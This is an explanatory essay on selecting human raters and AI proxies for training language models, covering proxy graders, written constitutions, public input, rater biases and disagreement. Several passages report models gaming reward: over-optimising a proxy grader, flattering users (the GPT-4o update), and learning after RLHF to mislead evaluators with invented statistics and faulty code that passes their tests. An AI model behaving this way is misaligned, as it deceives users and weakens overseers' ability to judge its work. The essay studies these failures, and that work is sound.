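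## The case for a small trusted group whose judgments AI extends

Asking raters the same question twice and checking their labels against verified answers both use up careful human judgment, which is scarce. A developer may trust only a handful of people to judge advice about an ageing parent, and those people cannot read 100,000 answers. The developer can collect a small number of judgments from them and have an AI extend those judgments to the remaining answers. Freedman suggested this in 2022, when she objected to the cost of hiring experts to do all the rating. If it works, the developer stays in close contact with a small team and still gets as many labels as a large pool would produce.

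The AI can learn from the trusted group by imitating their ratings or by following principles that they write down.

### Training a copy of an expert

The reward model in ordinary RLHF already imitates its raters, but it learns only which answer they chose and not their reasons. If an expert explains that they rejected an answer because it flatters the user and repeats an idea, the AI can apply those reasons to other answers.

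Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how far such comments can guide training. Their method pairs an expert, whose time is expensive, with a cheap AI grader called the proxy. The proxy grades the answers of the model in training, and reinforcement learning raises those grades. Every so often, the expert grades about 100 fresh answers. At first the expert's grades rise along with the proxy's. Eventually the model learns to produce features that earn high grades from the proxy but not from the expert, so the proxy's grades keep rising while the expert's fall. This is called over-optimisation. The researchers stop training when it begins, because they found the damage hard to reverse. They then collect new comments from the expert, use them to update the proxy, and resume training.

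The researchers tried two ways of updating the proxy. One changes only its instructions, for example by adding a rubric that summarises the expert's comments. The other fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's grades. When fine-tuning, they updated the proxy at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

The two test tasks were writing 1,000-word short stories and planning the first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment research. In both, a stronger AI model played the expert. As a benchmark, Ye and Benton trained the model directly on the expert's own grades, which took around 100,000 gradings. They then measured what share of that improvement each cheaper method recovered:

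| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Improvement with the expert's own grades | 39 points | 18 points |
| Share recovered by a proxy without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Share recovered with a rubric | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Share recovered with fine-tuning | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

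For research plans, the rubric did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed the expert's comments. A story grader trained only on the expert's numerical grades led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps of every update. A grader trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both.

The rubric method could save human experts a lot of time. If grading a story takes 20 minutes, 100,000 gradings take about 17 working years, while the 3,000 or so that the method used for stories take about six months.

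Ye and Benton also explain why a copy can work at first and then fail. To a first approximation, a small training step changes the expert's average grade in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's grade for an answer, and $A_{\text{pr}}$ is the proxy's grade for that answer minus the proxy's average grade for the prompt. Suppose the proxy grades one story 10 points above its average and another 10 points below. If the expert gives them 70 and 60, the average of $R_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}$ is +50, and training toward the first story helps. Many steps later, the model may have learned to write stories that score well only with the proxy. If the proxy's grades are still 10 points above and below its average, but the expert now gives the first story 55 and the second 60, the average is −25 and the same training does harm.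 The expert has to keep giving feedback because the stories change during training, even if the proxy does not. The formula is only a rough guide, since the expert's grades sometimes fell even when the two graders' scores were still positively correlated.

These results are good evidence that one AI can learn to grade like a stronger AI, but weaker evidence that an AI can learn to grade like a person, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the same company and may share habits that make imitation easier. Each task also had only one expert, so the proxy never had to handle disagreement between trusted people. And because the expert's grades defined success, a proxy that copied the expert's mistakes would still score 100%.

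### Writing down the principles

A trusted group can also write down what it wants, and an AI can then judge answers against those written instructions. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. Ye and Benton describe it as using language models to generate training data from a list of human-written principles.

Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, the model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model to produce the rewritten answers directly. In the second stage, an AI judge reads two answers and a principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Those choices train a reward model, just as raters' choices do in RLHF. In that first version, Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness, but the AI judge replaced human raters on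 harmlessness.

In the example of the two answers about regaining enthusiasm for a career, a principle against flattery would lead the judge to prefer answer A, with its five short suggestions, even if most raters enjoy the compliment in answer B. A written principle can therefore correct a bias that raters share, provided that whoever wrote it noticed the bias and the judge follows the text.

With this method, the views of a constitution's authors matter more than any rater's. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, naming Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, as the primary author and crediting Joe Carlsmith with writing significant parts. The document mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour instead of listing rules. Claude models use it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, so a sentence by one author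 can affect far more comparisons than a single InstructGPT contractor could have made.

Rating examples and writing down a policy suit different kinds of knowledge. Someone who can recognise a tactless answer but cannot define tact should rate examples. The AI can try to learn the pattern from those ratings, though it may also pick up habits the rater is unaware of. A group that has worked out a policy on medical advice can state it in a page, so the AI doesn't have to infer it from thousands of ratings. The policy will still leave some cases open, and the AI judge will decide those in its own way.

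### Asking the public about the principles

A few people can apply principles that many people have shaped. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public control of technology, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, and received 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's in-house principles.

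About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version stressed objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and it more often described good behaviour than behaviour to avoid. The model trained on it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics. But the researchers chose statements with broad support, which left out the principles on which people were most divided.

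OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's judgments with the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts. Without reading the Spec, they ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

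GPT-5 Thinking's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches the participants' judgments, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted it.

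OpenAI then tried two ways of finding changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. In the first, an AI found patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they raised agreement. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher did better on at least one delicate case, inferring, as the AI had not, that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects the researcher-led approach to work poorly as the number of participants grows. It also acknowledges that a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough, because people can't easily follow what it does.

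OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting some on grounds of principle or feasibility. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives examples. One adopted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI did not adopt this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had developed better safeguards.

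OpenAI's reason for overruling a preference that many participants shared on political content gives some support to leaving final decisions to a small group. Participants judged one conversation at a time. A tailored message can look harmless in a single conversation but become dangerous when a campaign sends a different version to every voter, and participants' rankings of single answers cannot show that danger. Overruling them also weakens any claim that the public governs the model. OpenAI did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant, and it was least likely to accept changes to the rules that no user can override.

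OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list improvements based on this public input in the September 2025 update to the Model Spec. The entries for three later updates, the last in August 2026, do not mention the process. OpenAI researchers have continued the work in another form with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that attaches explicit criteria from a crowd to contested prompts, so that readers can see which answers people preferred and why. Scores based on the criteria predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to produce the scores.

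### More labels from the same few people

An AI copy raises the number of labels per rater in the earlier error formula but leaves the number of raters unchanged. If five trusted people have individual deviations with a variance of 1, averaging their judgments leaves an expected squared error of 0.2 from those deviations, however many labels the copy produces.

That is enough to cancel an advantage in judgment. In the earlier example, 40 people hired at random had a shared bias of 0.5 and a total error of about 0.275. Five trusted people with a shared bias of only 0.3 would have a slightly larger error, 0.29, even if the AI copied their judgments perfectly. With 20 trusted people, the error would fall to 0.14. A developer who can find 20 such people therefore gains far more from adding the extra 15 than from any improvement in how well the AI copies their judgments.

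The AI will copy the group's judgments imperfectly, though, and its errors may not average out. An AI judge that slightly overrates long answers will do so consistently, so the error acts like a shared bias. If the AI adds 0.2 to the bias of the 20 people, their error rises from 0.14 to 0.30, and the developer would have done better with the 40 random hires.

Ye and Benton used the short stories to test two ways of choosing answers that might reveal these errors. One picked the answers on which the proxy seemed least certain, because its repeated grades varied most. The other picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither brought the proxy closer to the expert than picking answers at random. The test used only five to ten examples at a time to rewrite the proxy's instructions, so careful selection might still help when a developer fine-tunes a proxy on many more.

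People who write principles together can reduce individual biases by discussing them, which averaging ratings does not allow. If one of five authors dislikes any mention of religion and writes that into a principle, the other four can ask for a reason and strike it out. But no one will notice an assumption that all five share, and the AI judge will then apply it to every answer.

### Values the reward model already has

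The choice of raters also only partly determines how a reward model scores responses, whether the pool is large or small. A reward model usually starts as a language model, called the base model, already trained on a vast amount of text. If the base model is biased toward some values, the human comparisons have to overcome that bias before the reward model reflects the raters' judgments.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and the rest on Meta's Llama models. Each reward model scored every word or fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one pair, which a single developer had trained on the same comparisons, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored forms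 of "Freedom" highest.

To check whether this was a quirk of one question, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They sorted the answers using a psychologists' list of words for "agency" (individual achievement) and "communion" (relationships with others). The ten answers that Gemma reward models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama reward models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the models really rate the two differently.

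The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama language models assigned to these words, even in versions not yet trained to follow instructions. The raters therefore can't be its original source.

Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama model, using identical comparisons and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then persisted. In runs on another dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000. In a pair of reward models trained elsewhere, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that pair's training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's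 abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

These results are a problem for a small group that supplies only a few thousand judgments, which may leave much of the base model's leaning in place. The group can use an AI judge to produce more comparisons, but that judge also started from a base model. The total number of comparisons matters for large pools too. Three thousand people who make ten comparisons each have the same problem as 30 people who make a thousand each, because both groups supply 30,000. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors were in a better position because they made at least 200,000.

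The study's one-word answers are very different from advice about a parent's care. The study also measures how much reward models differ from one another, not how much they differ from the raters, so two reward models could agree with each other and both still depart from what the raters want. A developer can test for this by training several base models on the same comparisons and asking the raters to judge the cases where the resulting models disagree.

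### Principles that people can dispute

Defenders of written principles can accept that a few authors have great influence and reply that everyone can see what they wrote. Someone who thinks a model should write tailored political messages can quote the rule against it when arguing with the company, whereas someone who dislikes what a reward model has learned from thousands of ratings has no written rule to quote. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes this case, presenting the Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach.

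The contrast with ratings may be shrinking. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that a reward model trained on millions of human judgments can pick up behaviour, such as flattery, that its developers do not fully understand. Their proposed method, ARGO, trains an AI to turn such a reward model into a readable rubric. A developer could use the rubric to notice that longer answers earn more points and then correct the scores. But the rubric would describe the reward model after the fact, so critics would need to check how closely it matches the model's actual scores.

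Readable principles can also be applied in more than one way. OpenAI gives the example of a line in the Model Spec that says the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. People can read that line in many ways, and the AI that ranks answers by it has to settle on one. OpenAI found that its automated proposals could change with the base model behind the ranker. Two companies could therefore publish the same constitution and train models with different views, and a reader who compared only the documents would miss the difference. If companies also published the ranker's decisions on contested cases, critics would have something more specific to challenge.

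## Do selected raters make fewer of the errors people share?

A small trusted group improves on a crowd only if its members share less bias than other people do, whether the group rates answers itself or supplies judgments for an AI to copy. So we need to know which errors raters commonly make, and whether some people make them less often.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters preferred answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's views, and fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from those features. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage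 points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters had played the part of the user, so the user's views were often their own. Raters also favored truthful answers, so being false counted against an answer even when it matched the user's views.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the test measures how well a persuasive false answer convinces them, rather than how much they like answers that agree with their own opinions.

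The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the endorsement higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than many people assumed and varies between rater pools. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority's on 92% of a test set.

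| Dataset | Raters | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People recruited in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. When users made false claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points and HH-RLHF raters by three, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

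These figures give little support for using a small pool of raters. About 20 people had produced most of Anthropic's data when its researchers reviewed their raters, while anyone can vote in Chatbot Arena. Yet the overall preference for agreement was almost the same in both datasets. The pool recruited for variety had the weakest preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools may better capture people's objections to inappropriate agreement. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so we can't attribute the contrast to the raters alone.

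### Confident and lengthy answers

Raters also tend to trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and hid that instruction from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated overall quality. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

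The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to give higher scores to answers that sound sure.

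All the crowdworkers were native English speakers with a perfect approval record on earlier tasks. In a related test, they marked down an answer to the wrong question more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. Screening for diligence therefore doesn't seem to remove this bias.

The researchers' own checks suggest that some people can do better, but they don't show why. The researchers may have had more skill, spent more time, or been on their guard because they knew what the experiment was about. Hosking and colleagues think a trained, well-motivated pool or careful aggregation of several raters' judgments might reduce the problem, but they tested neither.

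Length has a similar effect. In the preference data examined in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the answers people chose were generally longer than the ones they rejected. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues replaced the usual reward with one based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. The tests used to measure improvement also favoured long answers, so the result is as much evidence about the tests as about the original raters.

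Some of this preference for longer answers may be reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want a thorough explanation and sometimes ask for one. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) says that longer answers are also more likely to contain mistakes, which raters may miss. It describes how some benchmarks correct for length by fitting a formula that predicts preferences from length and other features, then predicting them again without the length term. A developer can do this without hiring different raters, although it may also remove part of a justified preference for detail.

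### Wrong answers that become more convincing

The most direct evidence about selected raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. The researchers hired evaluators similar to those a careful developer might well hire. For questions about long passages, they hired 35 native English speakers experienced in this kind of work, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming problems, they hired ten students with Python experience. They trained the evaluators on practice examples, checked their error rates and paid them more for correct judgments.

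The evaluators judged answers from the same model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. The table shows how often they approved an answer that was wrong:

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Evaluators whose overall error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
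| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

RLHF raised the evaluators' approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers' accuracy. Most evaluators became worse at judging the answers, so the result fits a bias they share and can't be explained by a few gullible people.

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Training used only two simple tests per problem and none of the evaluators' tests, so the model had learned to pass the kind of test people tend to write.

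If a developer screens raters for their ability to spot errors in a model's current answers and then trains the model on their ratings, the errors that remain will tend to be ones those raters miss. The developer would therefore have to retest the raters on answers from the newly trained model.

Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators, so a more skilled group might have been misled less often. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The evaluators had only three minutes for each reading question, though the passages were typically several thousand words long. The correct answers to those questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so giving ordinary raters more time might help as much as finding better ones.

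### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to weigh a few people's judgment against many people's ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version, fully released by 25 April 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI added corrective instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

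Its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed.

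Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case shows that a few experienced people can notice a problem that many clicks conceal. It is weaker evidence for using a few raters in training, because the testers and the users gave different kinds of feedback. The testers spent a long time with the model, knew OpenAI's written standards and could describe a vague impression. A user clicked a button after one answer, and many users never click. If OpenAI had asked a thousand ordinary users to spend an afternoon with the model and describe its character, they might have noticed the flattery too. User feedback after the release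 helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong.

The testers' warning was also less specific than it seems in hindsight. They did not explicitly flag flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that a company has hundreds of signals to check before a release and says that relying on qualitative impressions feels risky. We remember the testers' warning because it proved right. To judge how reliable such testers are, we would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

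The lessons OpenAI drew from the case support both sides. It promised to give expert testing more weight and to block releases on qualitative grounds even when the metrics are good. It also promised to let more users test models before release and to seek broader, more democratic feedback on ChatGPT's default behavior.

### Selection needs people who differ

None of these studies selected raters for their resistance to a particular error. Whether that would work depends on how much people differ in that resistance. If everyone is equally susceptible to flattery, for example, no test can find raters who are less susceptible.

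Selection reduces a shared error more when applicants differ more in how often they make it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that applicants prefer a flattering but wrong answer 30% of the time on average. The developer tests each applicant on 50 such comparisons and hires the best-scoring fifth. If applicants' true error rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the people hired will make the error about 18% of the time. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, they will still make it about 28% of the time, because most of the difference between high and low scores was luck.

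The studies above don't provide this standard deviation. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, between 10% and 29% of evaluators did not get worse after RLHF, but each person judged too few answers for us to tell resistance from luck. A developer could check by testing the same raters twice. If the raters who do well on the first set of flattering answers also do well on the second, their resistance is worth selecting for.

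### People with a good record

Research on forecasting has tested selection more thoroughly, because forecasters eventually learn whether they were right. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a draft that they later developed into *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), analysed about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. They also analysed about 28,000 predictions by professional economists. For each question, they compared the average of the whole panel with the estimate of the person who had the best record and with the average of a few people with good records. The table gives the size of the error when the average individual's error is 1:

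| Estimate used | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole panel | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Person with the best record so far | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Two to ten people with the best records so far | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Person who did best last time | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Two to ten people who did best last time | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Relying on one top forecaster was worse than averaging everyone's forecasts. One economist had the best predictions in a *Wall Street Journal* panel for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, he ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation, out of roughly 50.

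Small groups did better than a single top performer, but their advantage over the whole panel was modest. Averaged over group sizes, only the groups of economists chosen on their latest results clearly beat the panel, with an error about 6% smaller. Some specific group sizes also did better, such as the seven people with the best records in the laboratory data, who had an error of 0.56 against the panel's 0.63.

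Averaging the judgments of seven people cancels less of their individual deviation than averaging those of a large panel, so the seven can reliably beat the panel only if they share less bias. The forecasting results therefore show that selection can reduce a shared error, as it must for a small pool to match a large one, but they also suggest that the reduction may be small.

*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* examined the same question in fantasy soccer, where millions of people pick real players and earn points based on how those players perform. It found that smaller, smarter crowds could be identified there too, even though luck plays a large part in the results.

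The method depends on having scores. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, recommends a select crowd for settings where you can rank the opinions. Without a record of past accuracy, people choose badly. Mannes and colleagues cite research in which people mistook confidence and talkativeness for expertise. A developer who picks raters by interview could therefore hire people for sounding sure, which is the same mistake Hosking and colleagues found in raters.

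### Small groups that talk

Discussion can also reduce a shared error, even among people not selected for skill. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this on 5,180 people at a live event in Argentina. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

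The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. Answering twice did not explain this, because second answers to questions the groups had not discussed reduced the error by less than 3%. The groups' answers were also less biased than the average of their members' first guesses. In a smaller laboratory replication, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together, and no simple rule for combining the initial guesses matched the groups' accuracy.

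One question from the event shows why more guesses don't always help. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford reports that there were 134 Roman emperors, but the average individual guess was 19.5. He suggests that people counted the famous ones they remembered. Somebody in an audience of 5,000 probably had a much better estimate, but averaging gave that person almost no influence. In a conversation, the same person could tell the others that the empire lasted for centuries and that most emperors are obscure.

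Other research on group size is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews work showing that when people are biased, small groups can be more likely than large ones to reach the truth, depending on how strong the bias is. It also cites a study in which crowds remained accurate despite political bias, and social influence made them more accurate and less polarised. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), a follow-up by some of the original team, extends the experiment to groups of language models and to harder tasks, such as reviewing research papers and detecting hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent.

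Discussion doesn't require a small number of raters, which may be the most useful point for a developer. The groups of five came from an audience of thousands, and averages were more accurate when each person came from a different group. A developer could copy this design by having 3,000 raters discuss difficult items in 600 groups of five. But discussion is well suited to estimating a number, because a good argument can move everyone toward the truth. When five people disagree about an ageing parent's right to refuse a care home, they may reach a consensus only because the others give in to the most stubborn member.

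### Moral judgment

Nobody can check a rater's moral judgments against later events, but psychologists can test whether those judgments change with something that should not matter, such as the order in which people read two stories. If professional philosophers resisted these influences better than other people, a developer would have a reason to trust them more.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave moral scenarios in different orders to several hundred professional philosophers, to other academics and to people outside universities. In one pair of scenarios, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, either by diverting it toward one person or by pushing one person into its path. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. Order affected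 the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a test of framing. They described the same choice between a safe and a risky rescue plan in terms of either how many people would be saved or how many would die. Philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less susceptible.

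In a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this advantage was not enough to support the usual claim that trained philosophers' intuitions are largely immune to such influences.

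These studies are evidence against hiring philosophers as raters just because they are philosophers. Selecting raters might still work, because universities don't choose philosophers for their resistance to order and framing effects. A developer could test applicants for this resistance directly by showing each one the same moral dilemma in two wordings, some weeks apart, and hiring those whose answers stay the same.

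Developers can also reduce order effects more easily by showing items in a random order, so that the effects tend to cancel across raters. Framing is harder to fix this way because the model chooses the words. If raters approve of a harsh policy when an answer describes it in terms of the lives it saves, training will reward the model for describing it that way.

### Who sets the standard

Consistency is only a minimum requirement. A rater who always answers "obey your parents" and one who always answers "do as you please" will both pass every test for order and framing effects. To choose between them, the developer has to decide which one is right.

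Selecting raters for moral judgment differs from selecting them for factual accuracy. Applicants who fail a test of spotting false statements can look up the answers and see where they went wrong, but those who fail a test of moral judgment may just disagree with the person who wrote it. InstructGPT's screening measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers, so it could not distinguish careless applicants from careful ones with different values.

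Criteria that seem neutral can also favour particular moral views. If a developer selected only people who are willing to consider both sides of a question, it would exclude someone who believes that a religious duty to care for one's parents is not open to debate. Many people hold such beliefs, and the developer would have excluded them without asking about religion.

A developer can at least measure this side effect by asking all applicants some unscored moral questions before hiring anyone, then comparing the answers of those who passed the test with those of everyone who applied. If 70% of applicants think it acceptable to move a parent into a care home against the parent's wishes, but 90% of those who pass think so, the test has changed the mix of moral views in the pool as well as its accuracy. The developer would have to defend that change on moral grounds, because the figures would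 not show whether it is an improvement.

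## Is disagreement error or a difference in values, and what does training do with it?

A developer who drops the raters who disagree most with the others assumes that the dissenters are wrong. Dropping them improves the ratings if that is true, but if they hold different values, it removes a moral view from the training data. The remaining labels won't reveal this loss, because the raters who produced them largely agree with each other.

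Raters can disagree because some are careless, the task is ambiguous, some have no stable preference, or they hold different values. Suppose raters compare two answers for someone whose ageing parent refuses to move into a care home. One answer explains how to overrule the parent, and the other how to bring help into the parent's house. Four raters pick the first answer for different reasons, but the dataset records the same label for each. The first rater read only the answer's opening line. The second was told to pick the more "helpful" answer and took that to mean the more practical one. The third has never thought about the matter and went by whatever came to mind. The fourth firmly believes that safety matters more than the parent's wishes.

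| Source of disagreement | If the same rater answers again later | Further check | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes, even on easy items | Include some plainly broken answers | Retrain or dismiss the rater |
| Ambiguous task | The answer usually stays the same | Ask raters how they read the question, clarify it, and see whether the split closes | Rewrite the instructions |
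| No stable preference | The answer changes, although the rater does well on easy items | Reword the question or swap the order of the answers | Allow "no preference" and give the label little weight |
| Different values | The answer stays the same, even in other words | Clarify the task and see whether the split remains | Keep the view in the data |

The type of task gives a first indication of whether raters disagree because of error or because their values differ. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks with one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement is error. At the other end are tasks such as judging whether a sentence is sexist, where raters draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement is information worth keeping. Some of these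 labels will still be mistakes, so Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study in which the researcher looks at each disagreement and asks whether clearer instructions would settle it.

Instructions can also be too clear. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and focused on getting high agreement. The researchers put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, which few viewers would agree with. A developer who tightens the rules until raters stop disagreeing may likewise get consistent labels that don't measure what the developer intended.

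### Asking the same person twice

For a whole pool, a short calculation separates wavering from lasting differences. Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ picks answer A on some item. Two answers from the same rater match with probability $p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2$. Averaging this over all raters gives the pool's self-agreement. Two different raters match less often if their probabilities differ, and the gap is

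$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between raters} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

Suppose 70% of labels favour A. If every rater wavers and picks A 70% of the time, raters agree with one another 58% of the time, and with themselves 58% of the time when they repeat the comparison. If seven raters in ten always pick A and the other three never do, raters agree with one another 58% of the time but with themselves every time. An ordinary dataset contains only the agreement between raters, so the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters could reflect wavering, firm differences or any mixture of the two.

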